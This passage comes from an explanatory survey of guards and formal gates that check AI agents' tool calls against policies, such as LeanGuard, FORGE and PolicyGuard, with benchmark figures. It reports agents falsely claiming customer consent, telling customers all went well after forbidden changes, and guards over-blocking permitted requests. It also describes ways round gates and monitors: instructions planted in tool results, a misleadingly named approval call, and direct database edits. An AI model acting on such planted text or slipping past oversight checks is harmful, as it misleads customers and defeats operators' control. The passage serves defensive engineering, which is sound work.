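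VeriGuard first lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the code until it passes them. Finally, Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the code meets its contract. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code or the contract.

The proof leaves two gaps. First, a model wrote the contract, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the policy. Second, a model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's data at runtime. If it takes the word "delivered" from a customer's message instead of the order record, a correct function will approve the wrong refund.

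On Mind2Web-SC, which tests web agents on rules about what certain users may do, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of violations, but nearly 9% of its refusals were wrong. In a separate test with attacks on agents, the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before Miculicich and colleagues added the proof step, so that test couldn't show what the proof contributed.

*interwhen* (2026) uses the proof language Lean in a similar way. For each policy rule, a model writes a specification, a program to check the rule, and a proof that the program matches the specification. The specification still depends on how a model interprets the policy.

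### Policy languages and solvers

Some errors are easier to find in a dedicated policy language than in general-purpose code. One such language is Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model drafts Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. A program checks the syntax, compares the policies with a schema of the permitted names and types, and looks for contradictions. Another component then comments on the draft, and the model revises it.

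A policy can pass all the automatic checks and still grant too much access. *AutoCedar* (2026) tests for this with floors, which set the access a policy must grant, and ceilings, which set the access it must not exceed. Its benchmark has 221 tasks with these limits already prepared. Checking against the limits tests what a policy means, but someone has to set them correctly.

Another method is to translate the policy into two formal versions and look for conflicts between them. In *MANTRA* (2026), one version models how each tool changes the world, and the other is a list of checks. The solver Z3 then searches for a sequence of tool calls on which the two conflict. A conflict shows that at least one version is wrong and gives an example to inspect. The search only covers sequences up to a set length, and it misses any misreading that both versions share.

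Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, chose Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. Their system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results as facts, along with which events could have influenced which. In simplified form, one of its airline rules is:

`Deny(call) :- BooksFlight(call), IncludesBags(call), not UserRequestedBags()`

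The rule refuses a call that books a flight with checked bags when there is no record that the customer asked for any. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a missing record here leads to a refusal. But in a rule that refuses calls containing secret data, a missing "secret" label would let the call through. The difference between prohibitions and preconditions in NOMOS therefore applies in this language too.

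Datalog always finishes and gives a single answer for a given set of facts, and FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. FORGE guarantees that a call the rules deny will not run, provided that it intercepts every relevant call and its facts are accurate. Facts taken from conversation are a weak point. According to *PolicyGuard*, FORGE's published airline policy finds these facts by searching messages for listed keywords. A customer who asks for bags in unexpected words might be unable to book them.

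Palumbo and colleagues state that a model's translation of a policy into Datalog is not guaranteed to be correct. They check that every relevant requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has support in the policy text. Other checks look for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment.

### Rules built into the tools

A builder who controls the tools can put the checks inside them. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that extracts chemical procedures from papers. A model converts an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they may relate, into tools. The agent can add or change records only through these tools. The tool for recording a temperature, for example, checks the number and its unit, and returns an explanation if either is invalid.

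Formal definitions in the ontology became checks the agent couldn't skip, while comments in ordinary language became guidance. On 30 papers, the system scored 0.826 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When Zhou and colleagues removed the checks and their feedback, the system recorded fewer complete synthesis steps. Checks with feedback can therefore improve the agent's work as well as block bad records, though extracting data is a less demanding test than refusing a customer's request.

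The database can enforce rules too. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating test tasks for agents, a model turns a written policy into triggers, small programs that a database runs whenever data changes. A trigger rejects an invalid change whichever tool requested it. But it can only use facts in the database, which may not include whether the customer consented.

The routes compare as follows:

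| Route | What its checks establish | What they leave open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Each rule can work with the available tools | Meaning, and rules that block each other | Writing a vocabulary for each domain |
| ToolGuard | The code passes tests written by a model | Cases that the tests omit or misread | Generating and reviewing code |
| VeriGuard | The code meets its contract for all permitted inputs | Whether the contract and the arguments are right | A verifier, and a model call at every check |
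| Cedar | Rules are valid and don't contradict each other | Whether they grant the right access | Preparing a schema, plus limits to test meaning |
| FORGE | Decisions follow from the rules and recorded facts | Whether the translation and facts are right | Recording events and reviewing rules |
| Checks in tools or databases | Every change through them meets the coded rule | Facts they don't store, such as consent | Access to the tools or database |

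### How much of a policy the model captures

The available measurements suggest that when models write rules, they leave out more than they invent. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write rules in their language of triggers, conditions and responses. For embodied agents, which act in a simulated or physical environment, the rules had 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, so they were nearly always right when triggered but missed almost three in ten hazards. In other tests, model-written rules caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

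GPT-4o's policy mapping for ToolGuard had a similar imbalance, and so did NOMOS's retail rules. These retail rules refused 80.5% of the calls that the hand-written rules would have refused, compared with 97.4% for airline. NOMOS produced no rule for two retail clauses, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The airline and retail rules still cut violations sharply, but nothing shows that a rule is missing while the agent is running.

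These figures come from different tasks, and o1 and GPT-4o are now old models, so the rates may have improved. They still suggest reviewing a draft by going through the policy sentence by sentence and checking which rule enforces each one, because someone who reads only the generated rules will mostly find them reasonable.

### Constraints a user states during the conversation

A company can review its policy before deployment, but not the limits a user sets while the agent is working. Zhang and colleagues compiled such limits into a state machine, a record that can change only in defined ways. The gate in their procurement test used this record.

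The agent's model extracts the steps from the user's opening brief, along with the dependencies between them and a code that marks each step as complete. A program then uses evidence to classify each step as to do, blocked, done or cancelled. It counts a step as done only when a valid receipt shows that the step ran, even if the agent says it has finished.

When the model matches a message to a step, it also notes whether the user has ordered the agent to repeat finished work. If the user changes the plan, the model extracts the revision, and the program can cancel a step, replace its prerequisites or remove one of them. One test project included these messages:

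| User's message, paraphrased | Change to the record | What the gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Get the insurance certificate | Done, once the receipt arrives | One execution |
| The client has changed the plan | Price negotiation cancelled | No further negotiation |
| Sort out the delivery insurance | None, because the step is done | No repeat |
| Where are we on final pricing? | None, because the step is cancelled | No execution |
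| The earlier result was wrong, so redo it | Repeat authorised for this request | One more execution |

Without the gate, the third message led the agent to repeat the insurance step, even though it could see an accurate checklist that marked the step as done.

The compiled records were nearly perfect. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple program that attempted every step the user mentioned, while the gate refused any step the record ruled out. The program succeeded in every episode with the correct record and in 99% with the compiled one. But the briefs listed every step with its completion code, and few real users write so clearly. The record also cannot represent limits such as a spending cap or a forbidden recipient.

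Rules compiled from a request can't include details that the user left out. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, a system in which a model writes permissions for each task from the user's request. One user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month" without naming an account, so the permissions could not restrict who received the money. A standing company rule could have restricted this, for example by allowing payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before.

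A user's limit should therefore add to the company's rules and never replace them. FORGE's method of combining rules suits this because any denial overrides any permission, so an extra prohibition can only narrow what the agent may do. For common limits, such as spending caps or approval requirements, a builder could prepare templates and have the model fill in only the values. Showing the user the completed rule before the agent continues would let them correct a misreading.

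## Checking each tool call against the history before it runs

Once a policy exists as rules, a gate applies them to each tool call just before it runs. The gate is a function with three inputs and two possible outputs:

gate(proposed call, trusted facts, trace) → allow or refuse

The trusted facts are values that the rules refer to, such as an order's status and owner. No model runs inside the function, so the same inputs always give the same decision, usually within milliseconds. Wrong facts can lead to wrong decisions, so a builder first has to choose where the facts come from.

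### Which facts a gate can trust

The NOMOS gate, as described earlier, takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. Suppose the customer with the wrong lamp has asked about a refund but has not agreed to one:

| Event | What the gate records |
|---|---|
| Customer asks whether a refund is possible | No confirmation |
| Order lookup returns the order record | Order 501 is delivered and belongs to user 17 |
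| Agent writes that the user has approved the return | Nothing |
| Agent calls the return tool for order 501 | Refused, because there is no confirmation on record |

Yu and colleagues exclude the agent's claims from the evidence the gate accepts, because otherwise the consent rule would only test whether the agent claims to have consent. An agent will make that claim if it has misread the conversation or is following an instruction hidden in a tool result.

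Agent-C's `action_confirmed` tool has the same weakness, so a builder must also leave out any tool whose output only repeats the agent's input.

Other tool results also need care because they often mix database fields with free text. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate, LeanGuard, that never treats free text as evidence. In the paper's example, a note planted in a tool result leads an unguarded agent to put the price difference from an exchange on an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard refuses the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the customer's account.

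In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how easily planted text can mislead a gate. They tested rules that check the source of a value, such as a payment's recipient. One planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that returned it prevented this without adding false alarms.

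### Four gates written by hand

The simplest gates are short functions that a programmer writes from the policy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four for the airline tasks in τ²-bench:

| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| `cancellation_eligibility` | Cancelling a booking that fails the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken |
| `baggage_allowance` | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy |
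| `passenger_count` | Changing the number of passengers |
| `must_read_before_write` | Changing a record that the agent has not read in this session |

Only the last gate needs the trace. The others compare the call with the current database.

These gates target what Reddy and colleagues call a silent wrong state. The airline's cancellation tool does not check the policy, so after a forbidden cancellation the database is wrong, no tool has reported an error, and the agent may tell the customer that all went well. With gpt-4o-mini, an older small model, 78% of the observed failures were silent. Rerunning the agent would not help an operator, who has no sign that the first run failed.

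| gpt-4o-mini on 50 airline tasks | No gates | Four gates |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Success, 15 runs per task with new random seeds | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| pass^5, first test | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The replication makes it unlikely that the improvement came from a lucky draw of seeds, but it reused the same 50 tasks, so it cannot show how the gates would do on new ones. Refusing is also the right answer in about half of the airline tasks, which favours gates. On the 26 tasks where a gate refused something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

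Reddy and colleagues also checked refused calls against the benchmark's reference solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. They then removed gates one at a time from a set that included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets. Success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose when they removed any of the others. Overall results can therefore be good even when one gate is nearly always wrong, so builders should audit each gate separately.

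In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids, so the gate has to read the booking itself. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still benefited, rising from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. Gates did not help on eight retail tasks, where success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance. The retail tools already refuse many forbidden calls, and a bug in the gates blocked some corrected attempts.

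These gates fail open, so if one crashes, the call goes ahead. This avoids false refusals caused by bugs, but it would be a poor choice for payments.

### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

AgentSpec gives hand-written rules a common form, so a builder can read and change them without searching through the agent's code. An example from Wang and colleagues covers money transfers:

| Part | In this rule | Effect |
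|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `Transfer` | The rule applies before any transfer |
| Check | `!is_to_family_member` | It takes effect if the recipient is not a verified family member |
| Enforce | `user_inspection` | The agent pauses and asks the user |

A rule can also stop the run, have the model reconsider, or carry out a preset action instead. Triggers can include the end of a task and changes in the environment, such as a car's sensors detecting a pedestrian.

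Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

- **Code.** The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that an agent tried to run after receiving risky instructions. Leaving out two categories in which the agent never wrote the fault it was asked for, the rate was 91%. About one in six of the flagged programs turned out to be harmless on inspection.
- **Household robots.** In simulation, the agent no longer completed any hazardous tasks, down from as many as 79% in one category. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
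- **Driving.** The simulated car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios.

Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so these results are better evidence that the language can express useful rules than that the rules will catch unfamiliar risks.

AgentSpec lets an action run if it triggers no rule. This makes it easy to add a few rules to an existing agent, but if someone forgets a rule, the action it would have covered runs unchecked.

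### LeanGuard's admission rule

LeanGuard, published in November 2026, refuses any call that its policy does not expressly permit. Developers write its policies in the proof language Lean. It allows a call only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. At least one **permit** covers the call.
2. The call meets every **requirement** that applies to it.
3. No **prohibition** applies.
4. Every relevant rule evaluates without an **error**.

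For the lamp, a permit covers the return tool. Among other requirements, the agent must have identified the customer, the customer must own the order, the order must have been delivered, and the customer must have confirmed this return. A broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement. The τ²-bench policies contain no separate prohibitions because Sankar and colleagues wrote every ban as a requirement.

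The fourth condition makes LeanGuard fail closed. If a rule requires that the shop has not already refunded an order, and the refund record is missing, LeanGuard blocks the call instead of treating the order as not refunded.

### Rules about earlier events

LeanGuard has three operators for rules that depend on the trace:

- **PREVIOUS:** a condition held at the last relevant event.
- **ONCE:** a matching event happened at some earlier point.
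- **SINCE:** a condition has held without a break since an earlier event.

A rule can restrict each operator to a time window, such as the last ten minutes, and to events that involve the same customer, conversation or record.

Suppose a shop wants an agent to change an order only when the agent's information about it is up to date. Its rule for any change is SINCE(the order is unchanged, the agent read the order), restricted to events on that order. The table shows whether this rule and the two alternatives would allow a change to order 501 proposed after each event.

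| Latest event | PREVIOUS (agent read the order) | ONCE (agent read the order) | SINCE (unchanged, agent read the order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads order 501 | True | True | True |
| 2. Customer confirms a new address for order 501 | False | True | True |
| 3. Agent changes the address on order 501 | False | True | False |
| 4. Agent reads order 622 | False | True | False |
| 5. Agent reads order 501 again | True | True | True |

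With SINCE, the gate allows the address change the customer confirmed in event 2, then refuses any further change until the agent reads the order again in event 5. Event 4 makes no difference because it concerns another order. PREVIOUS would be too strict because the customer's confirmation would block the change it authorises. ONCE would be too loose because one reading would permit any number of later changes.

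These operators can only find events that the host has recorded. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking, where harmless tasks often involve payments, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

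A record of approval can also be misleading. In one attack from another benchmark, STAC, the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`. The monitor did not flag the deletion because it treated the first call as approval based on its name, which does not show that a person approved anything.

All three operators refer to earlier actions. Rules about later actions, such as adding a citation after every search, are as hard to enforce for other gates as for Agent-C. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) leaves such rules for scoring after the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), like Agent-C, refuses a call only if it would make the rule impossible to satisfy.

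This limit applies to any monitor that can only cut a run short. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Schneider (2000) that such a monitor can enforce all safety properties and no others. A safety property is a rule that is broken at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation. A builder can often turn a duty into a rule of this kind by treating the end of the run as an action. The gate then blocks the agent from finishing while, for example, a citation is missing. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that supports rules about what an agent must do before it finishes.

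### What LeanGuard's theorem proves

A gate is a program and can have bugs. For example, faulty code for SINCE might overlook the address change in event 3 and allow another change. To rule out such bugs, Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their policy language separately, in temporal logic, a logic for statements about order in time. They proved that whenever LeanGuard allows a call, that call satisfies the admission rule under this definition. The proof covers every policy in the language and every possible history. Lean checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so they add no delay to individual calls.

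It follows that an agent cannot make a change that the Lean policy forbids, provided that two conditions hold:

- The facts LeanGuard receives match the real state of the system.
- Every call that could have a consequence passes through LeanGuard.

The theorem does not establish that the Lean policy matches the English one. A model drafted the rules, and Sankar and colleagues reviewed and corrected them by hand. The Lean policy has 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines, short enough for a person to read in full, as Anderson's reference monitor requires.

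The proof also does not cover the step that turns conversation into a record of consent. LeanGuard ties each approval to the exact action and arguments, but the experiments used a separate model call in place of the confirmation screen. That call sometimes produced incorrect approvals, including one that omitted the customer's limit on the payment.

### LeanGuard on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, once on each of 278 tasks in three set-ups. The first had no guard. In the second, LeanGuard told the agent only that a call had not run. In the third, LeanGuard also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

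| | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed data | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success, all domains | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the same rules determined which calls could run and which counted as forbidden. The drop in task success is more informative. The overall drop with bare refusals is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), but the smaller drop with feedback could be (p = 0.21).

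Nearly all of the loss came from retail, where almost every task involves a legitimate request, so a mistaken refusal usually makes the agent fail the task. One retail rule, which limits how often an agent may modify an order, may also explain part of the loss. It was stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 158 of the stopped calls violated it.

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across both guarded set-ups. The table sorts them by type of failure, and some calls fall under more than one type. The last column comes from replaying the unguarded runs through the same rules, except the stricter ones.

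| Type of failure | Example | Calls stopped | Calls that took effect without a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | Changing a booking without the customer's confirmation | 572 | 0 found, but the replay could not check consent |
| Invalid call | Using a tool that belongs to the customer's phone | 551 | 0 |
| Wrong order | Acting before identifying the customer | 411 | 17 |
| Banned by policy | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 | 3 |
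| Wrong state | Returning an order that has not arrived | 157 | 14 |
| Fault in the connecting software | A price with the wrong precision | 72 | Not applicable |

The number of stopped calls greatly overstates the harm prevented. For example, none of the invalid calls in the unguarded runs took effect, so stopping such calls prevents little harm. But the count of 33 forbidden changes is probably well below the true number, because it leaves out changes made without consent, which agents attempted 338 times in the guarded runs.

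Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether any completed call broke the English policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a guard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and feedback. The judge was one of the tested models, and some of its verdicts were wrong because it lacked facts that LeanGuard had used. Other verdicts concerned requirements that no Lean rule covered, such as not passing a customer to a human agent too early.

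### Calls outside the gate and tools with hidden effects

The theorem's second condition fails if the agent has another route to the same data. For example, an agent can bypass a gate on `cancel_reservation` if it can also run a script that edits the booking database. One safeguard is to keep the database password in the program that runs the gate, so that direct edits fail. The gate also does not check what the agent says, so catching false statements to customers requires a separate check.

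A general command line is harder to control. Listing a folder and deleting it can both be calls to the same tool that differ only in the text of the command. A rule that searches for dangerous words can miss a harmless-looking command that runs a script the agent wrote earlier.

LeanGuard blocks a call when it cannot determine what the call would do. On DTap, a benchmark that includes attacks, it blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands. Blocking these calls is safe, but it leaves the agent without a usable command line.

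Even a tool with a narrow purpose can do more than its name suggests. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of `write_file`, which is described as writing text to a file but also reports the text's length to a metrics service. A gate that checks the tool's name and the file path would allow the call, even if it sent information about a confidential file outside the company.

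Adam and colleagues propose checking a tool's effects, such as writing a file or sending data over a network, in three steps:

1. A program analyses the tool's code in advance and lists every effect it could have.
2. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each effect, and the analysis confirms that none is missing.
3. Before each call, the host compares the listed effects with the policy. If it allows the call, it sends limits to the sandboxes, such as the one folder where this call may write.

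The advance analysis is not enough alone because it runs before the agent chooses a path, so it would have to reject any tool that could write outside the permitted folder. The sandbox checks the actual path when the tool runs.

Adam and colleagues replayed three coding scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project online. This is harmless unless the file contains a secret key.

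| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Analysis of effects only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Adam and colleagues illustrated the method with three scenarios, too few to measure its reliability, and assumed that a correct policy was available for every call. The analysis worked on tools written in Rust and would be less precise for Python or JavaScript, which many tools use. It also cannot analyze what happens inside shell commands, so the prototype makes their file changes temporary and restricts their network access. The network restriction applies to whole websites, so it cannot allow an agent to read posts on a site while blocking it from writing new ones. For most builders, it is simpler to replace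 the command line with a few narrow tools and keep any remaining command-line access in a sandbox without passwords or customer data.

### The check in a deployed system

In June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification, an open standard with accompanying software that lets different host programs use the same policy. Companies that build agents with several frameworks therefore don't have to write the same gate for each one. The standard defines eight points at which the host can request a policy decision: at the start and end of a session, before and after each model query, before and after each tool call, on receiving input, and before releasing output.

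In Microsoft's example, an email agent may not write to people outside the company. The check works as follows:

1. The model proposes a call to `send_email` with an outside address.
2. The host pauses at the point named `pre_tool_call` and sends the specification's software a snapshot, which contains the call and any history or approvals that the policy needs.
3. The software combines the snapshot with information about the tool and any results from classifiers, then runs the policy.
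4. The policy returns "deny", and the host does not run the call.

The policy can be written in Cedar or in Rego, another established policy language. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a decision can also allow the call, allow it with a warning, send it to a person for approval, or change the content, for example by removing private data. If the software fails, it returns "deny".

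The software keeps no memory between decisions, so its decisions are easy to reproduce, but the host is responsible for the trace. If the host omits an earlier payment from the snapshot, the spending-limit check will undercount what the agent has spent. If it copies the agent's claim of approval into the snapshot, the policy will treat that claim as fact. The host also has to enforce the decision, because a call will still run if the host ignores "deny". LeanGuard's two conditions therefore also apply here, and whoever writes the host program has to meet them.

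## Using a second model to check what only the conversation shows

A gate can enforce a consent rule only if the host has a reliable record that the customer agreed. An approval button provides one, but many customer-service agents work entirely through chat, where customers can agree in any words they like. A verifier model can interpret those words, though it is slower than a gate and makes mistakes.

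### What a program reads badly

The airline policy in τ²-bench contains many rules about what people said. Before any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. Before booking, it must ask whether the customer wants travel insurance, and it may not add bags the customer didn't request. A booking without insurance looks the same whether the customer declined it or the agent never mentioned it.

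A programmer might try to detect agreement by searching the customer's last message for "yes", "confirm" or "go ahead". Suppose the agent has just listed the details of a flight:

| Customer's reply | Keyword search | Did the customer agree? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, book it." | Agreement | Yes |
| "Perfect, let's do that one." | No agreement | Yes |
| "Yes, but what would it cost with two bags?" | Agreement | Not yet |
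| "Don't go ahead until I've asked my wife." | Agreement | No |

Adding "perfect" to the list would fix the second row, but it would also approve "perfect, and what about Tuesday?"

*PolicyGuard* (June 2026) includes a proof that a guard needs the history to apply such rules. Suppose a guard sees only the proposed call, A, and estimates the probability that the call complies with the policy. Let p(H, A) be the true probability given the history, H. Measured by average squared error, the best guard of this kind does worse than one that also sees the history by

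E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

This is the average variance of p among histories that lead to the same call. If customers agreed to 80 of 100 identical bookings, the best estimate for a guard that sees only the call is 0.8 for each booking, and its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A guard that also reads the conversation correctly has an error of 0. If the call-only guard must allow or refuse, it either lets through 20 unauthorised bookings or blocks 80 legitimate ones, however capable its model is.

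The proof doesn't show that the guard has to be a language model. Of the 29 airline requirements that can't be checked from the call's arguments alone, the paper classes 10 as needing only an earlier lookup, so an ordinary gate can check them. The other 19 depend at least partly on what someone said.

### How PolicyGuard works

Before deployment, a model turns the policy into a checklist for each tool that changes data:

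1. It sorts the tools into those that change data and those that only read it.
2. For each tool that changes data, it lists the policy's requirements and the evidence that would satisfy each one.
3. It writes a separate file of general rules for people to review.
4. In a final pass, a model compares each checklist with the policy and corrects it.

The checklist for booking a flight includes searching for flights, offering insurance and getting the customer to agree to a full summary. The researchers compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand. The checklists fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements and partly covered eight. The checklists omitted the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip, and listed one free-bag allowance as three instead of four. The verifier therefore also receives the full policy, which takes precedence over the checklist.

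When the agent proposes a change, the host holds the call and sends it to the verifier with the policy, the checklist and the conversation. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. It is instructed to trust facts only if a tool result confirms them. If it blocks the call, it writes one to three sentences telling the agent what is missing. For example, if the agent tries to book without mentioning insurance, the message might tell it to offer insurance at $30 per passenger and then ask the customer to confirm the full booking. The agent can do this and try again. Calls that only read data skip the check.

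### Results on airline tasks

*PolicyGuard* compares this system with an unguarded agent and with ToolGuard, the system of generated guard code described earlier. The verifier was always the same model as the agent, so the gains can't come from a stronger verifier. The last two columns show how many tasks of each kind the agent passed in all four trials.

| Agent | Guard | pass^4 | Refusing tasks, of 24 | Acting tasks, of 26 |
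|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 0.52 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.72 | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 0.78 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.48 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 0.44 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 0.60 | 24 | 6 |

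ToolGuard's losses came from over-blocking, or refusing calls that the policy permits. It blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. In 200 runs, the Sonnet agent made 168 changes unguarded, 157 with PolicyGuard and 59 with ToolGuard. Sonnet already refused nearly every forbidden request, so ToolGuard could gain only one task that called for refusal, and it lost eight that called for action.

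ToolGuard's fixed error messages probably made this worse. PolicyGuard's message gives the next step, while an agent blocked by ToolGuard often retried with no indication of what to change. PolicyGuard's developers ran the comparison, but they gave ToolGuard a human-written mapping of policy rules to tools, while a model generated PolicyGuard's checklists.

Pooled across the three models, PolicyGuard's gain over an unguarded agent is statistically significant. In 20 cases only the agent with PolicyGuard passed a task in all four trials, compared with 5 cases in which only the unguarded agent did (p = 0.003). The split was 13 to 0 on tasks that called for refusal and 7 to 5 on tasks that called for action, and the second difference could easily be chance. PolicyGuard therefore made agents better at refusing, but there is no clear evidence that it helped or harmed their handling of legitimate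 requests.

The evidence for each model on its own is weaker. The 95% interval for the gain in pass^4 is 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 and 0 to 26 for Gemini. For Sonnet, which had the smallest gain, the researchers ran four more trials of each version. Over all eight trials, its average success rate rose by 4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5. PolicyGuard's advantage over ToolGuard is clear for Sonnet and Gemini, but for GPT 5.4 the interval runs from −4 to 16 points.

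In retail and telecom, GPT 5.4 passed just one more task out of 114 in each domain with PolicyGuard than without it.

### What the conversation and the second model contribute

One experiment tested whether the conversation mattered by giving a simpler verifier the policy without a checklist and removing all user and agent messages from the history. The verifier could still read tool calls and results. In 104 runs on acting tasks, it let no permitted change through. With the messages restored, 26% of runs on these tasks succeeded. Without the messages, it did slightly better on refusing tasks, succeeding in 99% of runs compared with 96%, because blocking everything is the right answer there.

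That result is unsurprising, because a verifier that can't see the customer's consent can do little except block. The 26% is more informative. Kang and colleagues report that the unguarded agent succeeded in 43% of runs on the same tasks, so a verifier with the whole conversation and the plain policy still blocked many legitimate requests. Adding the checklist brought success back up to 44%. The verifier needs the policy as well as the checklist, since success was 29% when it had only the checklist and treated every item as mandatory.

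In another test, the GPT 5.4 agent reviewed its proposed call before each change, using the same policy and checklist. Its pass^4 rose from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 when a separate verifier running the same model did the checking. The self-checking agent passed 20 of the 24 refusing tasks, and the agent with a separate verifier passed all 24. A separate check therefore seems to help even without a better model, though this is a difference of four tasks with one model.

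### PolicyGuide and advice before each reply

In August 2026 the same team published PolicyGuide, which also checks steps that don't involve a state-changing call. A model first turns the policy into a workflow graph. Each node is a step with a condition for completing it, and the connections show which steps may follow. The graphs for the three τ²-bench domains have between 104 and 158 nodes. Kang and colleagues compared the graphs with the policies by hand but did not edit the graphs.

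After each customer message, and before the agent replies, PolicyGuide does the following:

1. The verifier matches the conversation to the customer's open requests and adds any new ones.
2. For each request, it starts from the saved position in the graph and checks whether the conversation or a tool result satisfies each step.
3. It stops at the first unfinished step and writes advice on what the agent should do next.
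4. Ordinary code saves the new position and rejects any step that isn't in the graph.
5. The host adds the advice to the agent's context.

Suppose a telecom customer with an overdue bill writes that the payment has gone through. The saved position shows the agent has sent the payment request but hasn't confirmed the result. The verifier finds no tool result showing the bill as paid, so it tells the agent to look up the bill before saying it is paid. PolicyGuard would not run here, because neither the lookup nor the reply changes any data.

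The next table gives pass^4 for a GPT 5.4 agent. The last column is PolicyGuide's gain over no guard, with its 95% interval.

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.30) |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) |
| Telecom | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.42 (0.32 to 0.53) |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

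Most of the average gain comes from telecom, where more than half of the policy's requirements are ordered steps. There, the share of acting tasks the agent passed in all four trials rose from 4% to 55%. PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard is also clear in telecom, but the differences in airline and retail could be due to chance. Both systems scored 0.78 on airline tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

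### Giving the agent the graph without a verifier

PolicyGuide is complicated, so Kang and colleagues tested whether putting the graph in the agent's prompt would be enough. This version had no verifier, saved position or advice. The retail and telecom results below come from smaller sets of 40 tasks each, so they differ from those above.

| Domain | No guard | Graph in the prompt | Full PolicyGuide |
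|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.575 | 0.35 | 0.725 |
| Telecom | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

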